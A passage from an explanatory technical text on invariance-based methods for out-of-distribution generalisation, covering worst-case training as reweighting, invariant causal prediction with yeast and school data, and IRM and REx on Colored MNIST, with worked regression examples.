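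Bottou's telephone photographs show how this can happen. Someone might collect still photographs from ten websites and treat each site as an environment. If people who publish photographs of someone near a telephone mostly choose ones that show a call, the rule "near a telephone means calling" will predict well on all ten sites. Adding an eleventh site of the same kind won't help, but adding films might, because the link between being near a telephone and calling is weaker in films.

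The main objection to the premise that spurious relations differ among the training environments is that those environments may all share the same bias. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports simulations of a method that tries to learn when to use a proxy and when to drop it. A proxy is a feature that helps prediction only while its relation to the label holds. The method remained accurate when the disturbances in training were weaker than those in testing. But if no training environment disturbed the proxy, the method could not learn when to drop it.

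Researchers can respond by choosing environments deliberately. A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows can photograph cows on a beach. This works for the relations the researcher suspects, but the researcher has to hope that varied sources will happen to disrupt the others. The number of independent environments therefore matters more than the number of data sets. For example, ten hospitals that use the same scanner count as one hospital for any feature that comes from the scanner.

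Relations that vary across environments can still be selected if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a version of this for a model with separate causal and spurious features. If the number of training environments is no larger than the number of spurious dimensions, there is a classifier that uses only spurious features and still meets the requirement that the same rule be optimal in every training environment. It also makes fewer errors than the best invariant classifier in every environment where the spurious features are informative enough.

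### A case that low loss decides wrongly

In the structural-conflict case, the spurious relation can vary between environments while remaining useful in all of them. The regression example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, is a case of this. With σ² as the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y, a rule aX₁ + bX₂ has the risk

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

The table compares the causal rule with the rules selected by three different criteria based on the training risks. The last column gives the risk in a new environment where σ² = 10 and X₂ equals −Y plus noise of variance 1.

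| Rule | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Risk, σ² = 10 | Risk, σ² = 20 | Risk after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Lowest average risk (ERM) | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 74 |
| Lowest worst-case risk | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 75 |
| Equal risk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 81 |

All three criteria choose a rule that relies almost entirely on X₂. Worst-case risk puts slightly more weight on X₂ than ERM does. Equal risk chooses the rule furthest from the causal one, because the risks at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 are equal only if the expression in square brackets is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. This rule ignores the cause and has a risk of exactly 1 in both environments. The causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, so selecting for low risk would reject it.

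More data of the same kind would not change this. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar reversal, in which a spurious feature carries information about an unobserved cause of the label and its sign flips in the test environment. The ERM rule's test error was about 18 times its training error, and larger samples did not reduce that ratio.

Requiring one rule to be optimal in both environments does select X₁. The best weight on X₁ alone is the same in both environments, while the best weight on X₂ alone changes. If we treat a mixture aX₁ + bX₂ as a single feature, the multiple of it that best predicts Y is the same in both environments only if b = 0, or if the mixture is uncorrelated with Y and therefore useless. We can therefore detect that X₂ is unstable from how the best weights change, but not from the risks alone.

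Requiring the label to have the same conditional distribution in every environment is too strict for this example, because no set of features meets the requirement. Given X₁, the label has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₂ alone, both features together and the empty set also fail. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about methods that require prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment.

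Requiring equal risk works better when the noise in the label is constant, because the causal rule then has the same risk in every environment. In a variant from Arjovsky's thesis, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 1, and X₂ is βY plus noise of variance 1, where β is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The causal rule has a risk of 1 in both. But the rule 0.204X₁ + 0.060X₂ has a risk of about 0.2 in both, and a small adjustment to its weights makes the two risks exactly equal. With only these two environments, choosing the rule with the lowest equal risk therefore still selects one that uses X₂.

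A third value of β removes this rule. For fixed weights a and b, the risk is a quadratic function of β with leading coefficient 2b². A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so equal risk in three environments requires b = 0. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses a similar argument to prove that equal squared error recovers the causal weights in a linear model. The proof assumes that the causes are among the inputs, the noise in the label is constant, and every input has three distinct interventions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a related result, in which the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk is the causal one if the noise is constant and the environments differ in a suitable way.

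The premise that the selection rule detects unstable relations holds only for some rules, and which ones depends on what varies across environments. Requiring equal risk in every environment can be enough if only the strength of a spurious relation changes, but it can select the spurious feature if the noise in the label changes too.

### Worst-case training as reweighting

It may seem odd that minimising the worst-case risk gives almost the same answer as ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues explain why. They consider a slightly more general problem, with a baseline rₑ for each environment that stops noisy environments from dominating. Minimising the largest value of Rᵉ(f) − rₑ is the same as finding the smallest number M for which some f satisfies

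Rᵉ(f) − rₑ ≤ M for every training environment e

This is a constrained optimisation problem, and under standard conditions its solution comes with a weight λₑ ≥ 0 for each constraint. The weights sum to 1, and only environments that reach the maximum can have a positive weight. At the solution, the gradients of the risks, multiplied by these weights, add up to zero. That makes the solution a stationary point of

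Σ λₑRᵉ(f)

which is the average that ERM would minimise if each environment supplied a share λₑ of the data. For convex problems such as linear regression, the solution also minimises this average. As Bottou puts it, the robust approach amounts to mixing the environments in the right proportions.

In the regression example, the noisier environment always has the higher risk near the solution, so it gets all the weight, and the lowest worst-case risk is the lowest risk at σ² = 20. If we set each baseline to the variance of Y in that environment, the environment with σ² = 10 gets all the weight instead. Any other mixture behaves like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the best coefficient on X₂ is always between 0.909 and 0.952, which is far from the causal rule.

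Weights of 2 and −1 do lead to the causal rule, but one of them is negative. The noise variances cancel, because 2 × 10 − 20 = 0, and the weighted risk reduces to b², which is smallest when the rule ignores X₂. The value of a then has to come from the data in either environment, which give a = 1. Bottou uses search queries to show why negative weights can describe a real situation. Some queries gain popularity from day to day and others lose it. If a query makes up 3% of searches on Wednesday and 4% on Thursday, no positive mixture of the two days gives 5%, but twice Thursday's share minus Wednesday's does. A trend can easily bring the query to 5% on Friday, and worst-case training on the earlier days offers no guarantee for that case.

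Arjovsky therefore distinguishes worst-case risk as a goal from worst-case training as a method. Over all environments in which X₂ can take any value, the causal rule has the lowest worst-case risk, because a large enough change in X₂ can make any rule that uses it arbitrarily bad. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a general result of this kind for linear models, in which the causal parameter minimises the worst-case squared error over a suitably wide class of environments. Minimising the worst-case error over two training environments is a different problem, and in the regression example its solution is nearly the opposite of the causal rule.

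Reweighting can still help in an underspecified case, particularly when the informative environment is rare. Suppose environment 2 in the earlier example, where X₂ = −Y, supplies only 1% of the data. The pooled loss is then 0.04(1 − a)² Var(Y), while the worst-case loss is 4(1 − a)² Var(Y). If we again accept losses of up to 1% of Var(Y), a can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 under the pooled criterion, but only from 0.95 to 1.05 under the worst-case criterion. Reweighting helps here because the causal rule already has the lowest loss in both environments.

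### Whether future environments vary in the same ways

If future environments vary in the same way as the training environments, there may be no reason to want a causal predictor. Arjovsky points out that ERM is essentially the best available method when training and future environments are random draws from one population, we care about average risk, and we know nothing else about the problem. In the regression example, the pooled rule has an average risk of about 0.94 in the two training environments, against 15 for the causal rule. Ignoring X₂ would therefore make predictions much less accurate if future environments are like these.

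How often X₂ would have to reverse before the causal rule became the better bet can be worked out from the table. Suppose a future environment is a reversal with probability p and otherwise resembles the two training environments. The average risks are equal when

0.94(1 − p) + 74p = 15(1 − p) + 10p

which gives p of about 0.18. If reversals are rarer than that, the pooled rule does better on average, even though its worst-case risk is much higher. The size of the change matters as well. For an intervention that sets X₂ to one million, one such environment in about 60 billion would be enough to favour the causal rule. Arjovsky accepts that averaging over a probability distribution of future environments would make sense, but doubts that people can usually write such a distribution down, and he uses worst-case risk instead.

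The argument therefore requires that the same kinds of relation vary in future as in training, though possibly by more. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes this explicitly. *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) limits the extra variation to shifts up to γ times as strong as any weighted average of the observed shifts, and shows that the worst risk over these shifts equals a weighted combination of risk functions. A user who can plausibly bound future shifts can then choose a compromise between the pooled rule and one that guards against much larger changes.

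Such a bound doesn't cover a relation that never changed in training, because γ times a shift of zero is still zero. This problem can arise with ordinary equipment, as it did when the two retinal networks behaved alike on four cameras and differently on a fifth. Only knowledge of how the data arise offers real protection, and it can also show that a causal predictor is more cautious than necessary. According to Arjovsky, the causal predictor is the only invariant one if future environments may include every intervention that leaves the label's mechanism alone. If fewer interventions are possible, other predictors can be invariant too. When the label is an animal's species, for example, a rule that used only causes would have to ignore the animal's shape, which is a stable effect of the label.

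## Invariance tests on measured variables

The theory of selecting across environments is strongest when the inputs are measured variables, such as gene activities or exam scores, rather than pixels. With p variables, there are 2ᵖ subsets that could be the label's direct causes, and a researcher can test whether each subset predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed this test into a statistical procedure with a guarantee against wrongly identifying variables as causes.

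### Testing every subset

Invariant causal prediction needs data from several environments and a significance level α, say 5%. It has three steps.

1. For every subset S of the inputs, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the distribution of the label given the variables in S is the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject this hypothesis.
3. Return the variables that belong to all of the subsets kept.

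The linear version tests whether one set of regression weights fits every environment, with noise that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the variables in S. A quick test fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of its errors in each environment with those in the other environments. The researcher must know which environment each observation came from, but not which variables the environments disturbed.

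Let S* be the true parents of the label. If no environment intervenes on the label and no hidden variable interferes, the hypothesis is true for S*, so the test rejects S* with probability at most α. Whenever the test keeps S*, the output Ŝ is an intersection of sets that include S*, and it cannot contain a variable from outside S*. Therefore

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 1 − α

This bound does not depend on the number of subsets, even though the procedure may run thousands of tests. The output can include a false cause only if the procedure wrongly rejects S*. Wrongly keeping another subset can only remove variables from the intersection.

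For the same reason, the output may be empty. A test with little power keeps many subsets, and if any two of them have no variable in common, the output is empty. If there is only one environment, the empty set always passes. A procedure that always returned the empty set would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee is useful only if the environments differ enough for the test to reject the wrong subsets. An empty output means that the data are not enough to identify which variables are causes, not that the label has no causes.

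### A worked example

Take the graph X₁ → Y → X₂ again, but let the noise in the label have the same variance everywhere:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1

X₂ = Y + noise with variance w

All the noise is normal with mean zero, so the regression weights and the error variance fully describe the distribution of Y given the inputs. The table gives both for four possible environments.

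| Inputs | A: v = 1, w = 1 | B: v = 4, w = 1 | C: v = 1, w = 3 | D: v = 4, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | error 2 | error 5 |
| X₁ | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 |
| X₂ | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.83, error 0.83 | weight 0.40, error 1.20 | weight 0.63, error 1.88 |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.75 and 0.25, error 0.75 | weights 0.75 and 0.25, error 0.75 |

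Suppose we have large samples from A and D. The test rejects the empty set because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. It rejects X₂ alone because its error nearly triples, and it rejects X₁ and X₂ together because their weights change. Only X₁ passes, so the output is X₁.

This is a structural-conflict case, so ERM and worst-case training would both use X₂. Invariant causal prediction avoids this because it only compares each subset's performance across environments and doesn't compare the errors of different subsets.

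Different sets pass with other pairs of environments. With A and B, both X₁ and the pair of variables pass, and their intersection is still X₁. With A and C, both X₁ and the empty set pass, so the output is empty.

### What invariance identifies

Even with unlimited data, several subsets can pass the invariance test. Patel (2026) reports in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all the label's parents and none of its descendants (the variables the label affects, directly or through others). The parents are therefore the smallest invariant subset, but usually not the only one.

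In a causal graph, once we know the values of the label's parents, any other variable that the label does not affect gives no further information about the label. Adding such a variable to the parents therefore leaves the label's conditional distribution unchanged in every environment. With k such variables, there are 2ᵏ invariant subsets. Given enough data, all of these subsets lead to the same predictions, but a scientist who wants to name the causes has to justify choosing one subset over the others.

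Patel checked the description on eight random models, each with eight inputs, three of which were parents. The test kept the true parents every time. It also kept 92% to 100% of the sets that added one harmless variable to the parents, so the parents are not the only invariant set. It both kept the parents and rejected every smaller subset in only 38% of the models with 500 observations, but in 88% with 2,000.

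### How the two conditions fail

Patel calls one condition descendant activation. For every subset that contains a descendant of the label, the distribution of the label given that subset must differ between at least two environments. Environments A and B in the table violate this condition because the mechanism that produces X₂ is the same in both, so the pair X₁ and X₂ passes the test. The intersection is still correct, but the previous section also mentioned using a stability test to choose the function with the lowest loss among those that pass, which here is the pair, with its error of 0.5. Its predictions would get worse if the mechanism that produces X₂ changed.

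The other condition, parent activation, requires the same kind of difference for every subset that lacks a parent. Environments A and C violate it because the distribution of X₁ is the same in both. Leaving out X₁ then has no visible effect on stability, and the output is empty.

Intervening on every parent does not guarantee that the method will identify any of them. Peters and colleagues give an example with two parents, in which Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise. The two effects of X₂ on Y cancel. Setting X₂ to zero in one environment and X₃ to zero in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, provided the noise terms in X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and the method returns no variables. Such exact cancellation is a coincidence, and it disappears if the interventions set the variables to anything other than their usual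 averages.

A less contrived failure casts doubt on Patel's simpler check for parent activation. The check requires that each parent's distribution, given the other parents, shifts in some environment, and that the shift does not cancel out before it reaches the label. Consider the chain Z → X₁ → Y, with environments that differ only in the distribution of Z. The distributions of X₁ and Y both shift, but the distribution of Y given Z alone is the same everywhere, because the mechanisms from Z to X₁ and from X₁ to Y are unchanged. The sets {Z} and {X₁} both pass the invariance test and have nothing in common, so the output is empty. Patel's theorem still holds, since it assumes parent activation directly, but the simpler check doesn't seem sufficient to establish parent activation.

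In one experiment with 1,000 inputs and four true parents, Patel reduced in stages the number of environments that shifted the parents. The score was the number of variables in both the output and the set of true parents, divided by the number in at least one of them. The intersection rule scored 0.41 when every environment except the undisturbed one shifted every parent, 0.15 when each parent shifted in only one environment, and 0.03 when the parents never shifted. Most of the loss came from nearly empty outputs, not from false causes.

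For linear models with normal noise, the kind of variation between environments matters more than the number of environments. Peters and colleagues proved, for example, that intervening separately on each input in a way that changes its mean is enough to identify the causal predictors. Two environments can also be enough, if the second disturbs the noise of every input at once by independent random amounts.

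### When the test itself is wrong

The guarantee assumes a test that rejects the true parents no more often than its significance level allows. Peters and colleagues had such a test in their simulations with linear models, which used 1,000 data sets in each of 100 settings. Invariant causal prediction named a false cause in at most about 5% of the data sets, while each competing method erred at least 40% of the time in some settings. Because of this caution, invariant causal prediction was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-normal noise, was best in 54.

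A valid test is harder to build without assuming linearity. Patel compared several designs on simulated data with five environments and measured how often each rejected the true parents. The nominal rate was 0.05.

| Design | Linear mechanism | Nonlinear, unbounded | Nonlinear, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group by predicted label | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
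| Group by the inputs, flexible model | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 |

The design that groups observations by predicted label compares prediction errors between environments within each group. But observations with the same predicted label can have very different inputs, so each group can still contain a different mixture of inputs from each environment. The generalised covariance measure predicts both the label and the environment from the inputs, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It fails because, under strong interventions, the inputs almost determine the environment. Invariance is informative when environments differ a lot, but those environments have few comparable observations on which to test it.

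A rejection rate of 0.493 for the true parents reduces the guaranteed probability of a correct output from 95% to about 51%, and a rate of 1.000 removes the guarantee. Patel's preferred design groups observations by their inputs and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its rejection rate for the true parents is much closer to the nominal rate, but it has less power. It rejected a candidate set made up of the parents plus a descendant only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same model without grouping.

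The older linear version also did well in Patel's experiment with 1,000 inputs. At the largest sample size, it scored 0.50 for overlap with the true parents, while the new intersection rule scored 0.41. Neither output any false causes at that size, but the new rule averaged 0.38 false causes per output at half the sample size.

### Hidden causes and changes to the label

A hidden common cause can make the true parents fail the test. Let H be an unrecorded variable with variance 1, and let

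X₁ = H + N

Y = X₁ + H + noise

An environment that raises the variance of N from 1 to 3 lowers the regression weight on X₁ from 1.5 to 1.25. The test rejects X₁, although X₁ causes Y and its effect has not changed. The test also rejects the empty set, so the output is empty.

For such cases, Peters and colleagues propose the weaker hypothesis that some weights, not necessarily the regression weights, give Y minus the weighted inputs the same distribution in every environment. In this example the weight 1 works, because Y − X₁ is H plus noise and neither distribution changes. No other weight works, so the method recovers X₁. The approach requires H to have the same distribution in every environment. It also takes a lot of computation, because ordinary regression no longer finds the weights, and a brute-force grid search grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

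If a researcher ignores hidden variables and runs the ordinary test, the output can include a variable that is not a parent of the label. Peters and colleagues show that every variable in the output is still an ancestor of the label, meaning a direct or indirect cause, under two conditions. The test must be perfect, and every independence in the data must reflect the causal graph rather than an accidental cancellation.

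Interventions on the label usually make the output empty because they break the relation for every subset, as in the previous section's regression example, where the variance of the noise in Y changed. When there are many environments and interventions on the label are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest keeping a subset if it is invariant after dropping at most V environments, for a small V chosen in advance. This doesn't help with two environments, because dropping one leaves a single environment, in which the empty set passes.

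Some methods require the label's noise to change between environments. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole causal graph, even when the mechanisms are nonlinear. Their theorem assumes that the noise of every variable shifts, including the label's, and that there are no hidden common causes. They tested the resulting algorithm on synthetic data. Someone who knows only that the environments differ may not know whether this assumption about the label or the opposite one is closer to the truth.

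### Yeast genes and school records

Gene-deletion experiments offer a rare chance to check the method against real interventions. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, treating 160 ordinary samples as one environment and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene as the other. When the method named gene A as a cause of gene B, they could check this using the strain without gene A.

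To keep the check fair, they split the deletion strains into three parts and made each prediction that gene A affects gene B without the part containing the deletion of gene A. They also left out any deletion of gene B, since that would be an intervention on the label. A prediction counted as correct if deleting gene A moved gene B's activity below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of its values in ordinary samples. About 9.2% of pairs met this criterion, so random guesses would be right at that rate.

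Six of the eight predictions that could be checked against the data were correct. Eight independent random guesses would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. Peters and colleagues also took the eight strongest predictions from each of four other approaches, and only one or two of each eight were correct. The result depended somewhat on their choices. A different way of preselecting candidate genes gave five correct predictions out of eight, and a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit gave nine out of 21. Both rates are still far above the 9.2% expected from random guessing.

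This is good evidence that the method's rare predictions are often correct, though eight is a small sample. The method also missed nearly all the effects in the data, where roughly 800,000 of about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target met the criterion. The criterion also counts indirect effects, so the six successes confirm that the predicted genes were causes, but not that they were direct causes (parents).

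In a second application, Peters and colleagues used observational data on 4,739 American pupils to study what affects whether a pupil later completes a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by splitting the pupils by whether they lived more or less than ten miles from a four-year college. Such a split is safe if the splitting variable is not an effect of the label. This condition holds here because distance to college comes before the degree. Sorting the animal photographs by landscape breaks the condition if the label affects the landscape. In the school data, the method found effects of the pupil's test score and of having a father without a college degree. Both seem plausible, but the data include no intervention to check them against.

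### The cost of the search

The school data had 13 attributes, which made 8,192 subsets to test, and 1,565 of them passed. Each further variable doubles the number of subsets, so 30 variables give more than a billion. A search can stop early if the empty set passes, because the output must then be empty. When the output is not empty, the full procedure has to test every subset.

For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues used a standard prediction method to preselect ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested only the 176 subsets containing up to three of them. This shortcut is safe only if the preselection keeps all the true parents, since a dropped parent becomes a hidden variable.

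Fan and colleagues replaced the tests with a single objective in 2024. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, describe this estimator and extend the idea from averages to quantiles, so that it can find causes that matter mainly for extreme values of the label. With equal weights on the environments, the least-squares version minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ(β) + γ Σⱼ 1(βⱼ ≠ 0) Σₑ (E[(Yᵉ − βᵀXᵉ)Xⱼᵉ])²

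The first term is the total risk of the linear rule β. The second term adds a penalty for each variable the rule uses that is correlated with the prediction error in at least one environment. The penalty is zero when the rule is the best linear rule for its variables in every environment. A rule that uses no variables also has zero penalty, but its risk is high.

With environments A and D from the table, X₁ with weight 1 has zero penalty and a total risk of 2. The best pooled rule on both inputs has a lower risk of 1.33 but a positive penalty, so the objective favours X₁ only when γ is above about 3.5. In the regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the threshold is about 160, because X₂ reduces the risk far more. It is therefore hard to know how large γ must be without knowing how strong the conflict is. However, the estimator can recover X₁ in the regression example, where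 invariant causal prediction returns nothing. The estimator requires only that the noise in the label average zero given the parents, not that its distribution stay the same.

Computing this estimator exactly still means going through the subsets. Gu, Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even with linear relations and only two environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of variables. Fu and Jiang report that Gu, Fan and colleagues obtained an efficient estimator by making a stronger assumption about what can be learned from the environments.

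A worst-case result does not rule out methods that are fast on many practical problems. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, score each subset by how much its regression weights and its risk vary between environments. Peters and colleagues had already used constant weights and constant error variance as a simplified version of their hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues' advance is the search method, which represents the choice of variables by zeros and ones and uses a branch-and-bound algorithm to discard whole groups of subsets once it can show that none of them beats the best subset found so far. If stopped early, the algorithm still bounds how far its answer can be from the best one.

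To decide whether a variable is a cause, Zhang and colleagues find the lowest score among the subsets that exclude it. If that score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant subset must contain the variable, so it is a parent. In the worked example with environments A and D, the only subsets without X₁ are the empty set and X₂ alone. Neither is invariant, so X₁ must be a cause. With A and C, the empty set has a score of zero, so the method can't determine whether X₁ is a cause. Zhang and colleagues report that this procedure found more true causes than invariant causal prediction in their experiments, while still controlling false ones. The main version assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes. The hardness result also covers linear problems, so some inputs could still make the search very slow.

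## Invariance penalties for learned features

When the inputs are photographs, a researcher can't find the causes of a label by searching through fixed subsets of pixels, because the outline of a cow falls on different pixels in every picture. Text raises the same problem. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on who did what to whom, and no fixed list of words captures that. For data like these, a method has to learn the features as well as the rule that uses them.

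### The IRM problem

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the pair with the lowest total risk, subject to the condition that one classifier is optimal everywhere:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than w

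This is the "one optimal rule" condition from earlier. For cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities) and squared error, it means that the expected label given the features must not differ between environments, at least for feature values that occur in more than one. If Φ returns only the landscape of the animal photographs, and 80% of those with grass show cows in one country but 90% do in the other, no single classifier gives the best probabilities in both. If Φ returns the animal's shape, one classifier can be optimal in both countries. But if the loss only counts errors, predicting "cow" whenever there is grass is the best prediction from the landscape in both countries, so the condition does not exclude it.

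The problem is hard to solve directly because checking a single candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in every environment, and training a network involves many thousands of small changes to Φ.

### From IRM to a trainable penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, that ordinary gradient descent can handle. They begin by replacing the condition with a penalty:

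Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)]

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Next they restrict w to linear functions, so that D has a simple formula. The obvious choice is the squared distance between w and the least-squares weights for that environment, but this behaves badly. Take the regression example with X₁ → Y → X₂, and let the representation be (X₁, cX₂) with w = (1, 0), so that w uses only the cause. When c is small, least squares compensates with a large weight on the second feature. With σ² = 10, the squared distance is about 84 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01, then drops to zero at c = 0. Gradient descent would move away from the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how much w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

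D = ‖E[ΦᵀΦ]w − E[ΦᵀY]‖²

In the example this equals c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

A further problem is that one can shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty goes to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w, and they show that for linear predictors it is enough to let Φ return a single number and to set w = 1. The last step is to notice that the penalty is then, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w, which makes sense for other losses too. The result is IRMv1:

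minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ

Φ is now the whole predictor. The penalty is zero if multiplying all its predictions by a common factor would not reduce the risk in any environment. For squared error, this means

E[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)] = 0 in every environment

On the regression example, this is enough to find the causal rule. For a rule aX₁ + bX₂, the condition becomes

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

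The condition holds for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0, and then a must be either 1 (the causal rule) or 0 (always predicting zero). The causal rule has the lower risk, so IRMv1 selects it as λ grows, whereas ERM, worst-case training and equal risk all selected X₂.

The simplifications differ in how much they weaken the invariance condition. Replacing the strict condition with a penalty allows some violation at any finite λ. In the regression example, λ has to be roughly 16,000 before the weight on X₂ falls to 0.1, because the penalty is very flat near the causal rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath and colleagues, confirms that replacing several linear outputs with a single number allows the same predictors. Restricting w to linear functions weakens the condition much more. The original condition compares the expected label at every feature value,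 while IRMv1 checks one number per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that this could admit predictors that are not invariant. They expected the risk term to exclude those but left open whether it always does.

The objective is also non-convex, even for linear rules, so the result can depend on where training starts. With squared error, the penalty is zero whenever a network fits every training label exactly, whatever features it uses. The next section discusses this problem.

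### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. The label is a linear function of some causal variables, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of them. The inputs are a linear scrambling of the causal variables and other variables, from which a linear map can recover the causal ones. Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires more than

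d − r + d/r

training environments. If a representation of rank r then has one optimal linear classifier for all of them, that classifier is optimal in every other environment too.

With 20 inputs and a representation that keeps 10 features, the formula gives 12, so 13 environments are enough. If it keeps only one feature, the formula requires 40. Each new environment is supposed to remove one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, so the environments must not be redundant. Arjovsky and colleagues call this "linear general position" and show that almost every set of environments meets it.

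The requirement cannot be met in practice for images, where d is the number of pixels. The theorem is also only loosely connected to the method. As *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, notes, the IRM objective does not control the rank of Φ, and the theorem does not cover cases with fewer environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues accept that the number of environments their theorem requires is pessimistic. Their simulations used ten causes of the label, ten effects and only three environments. IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, some of which included scrambled inputs or a hidden common cause. They hoped for a similar theorem about nonlinear representations but could not prove one.

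### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a data set they built from images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then coloured the digit red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but used the other colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

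Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while a classifier that recognises every digit correctly from its shape is right only 75% of the time. A method that selects for low training loss should therefore choose colour. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
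|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 (0.2) | 17.1 (0.6) |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 (0.9) | 66.9 (2.5) |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 (0.2) | 73.0 (0.4) |
| Best invariant rule (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than the 85% that colour alone would give on average, so the network had presumably also memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy was far below chance. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a network trained without colour.

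This shows that the penalty can overcome a strong conflict with only two environments. It is weaker evidence that someone could have found this network without the test data. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, but for IRM they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the network with the best IRMv1 objective on the training environments did worse in the test environment than a predictor that always returns zero.

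### Penalising differences in risk

Risk extrapolation (REx) replaces the derivative with a simpler quantity, the variance of the risks across environments:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β·Varₑ(Rᵉ(f)) over f

As β grows, this becomes the "equal risk" condition from earlier, with the lowest risk as a tie-breaker.

We can work out what it does on Colored MNIST using a simplification by Kamath and colleagues, who reduce each image to two bits. Write the label Y, the digit's shape X₁ and the colour X₂ as 1 or −1. Let k be the average of X₁Y, which is 0.5 when shape is right 75% of the time. Let m be the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training environments and −0.8 in the test environment. The squared-error risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is

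1 + a² + b² − 2ka + 2bm(ka − 1)

The risk can be equal for two values of m only if b = 0 or a = 1/k. Under this restriction, the risk is lowest at b = 0 and a = k, so REx with a large β selects the rule that uses only shape. REx needs only two environments here, whatever k is.

REx works on this problem because Arjovsky and colleagues flip labels at the same rate in every environment, so the shape rule has the same risk in each. If they had flipped 10% of the labels in one environment and 25% in the other, REx would penalise the shape rule for a difference unrelated to colour. In the regression example, the noise in the target does differ between environments, and requiring equal risk selected X₂.

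### Calibration in every environment

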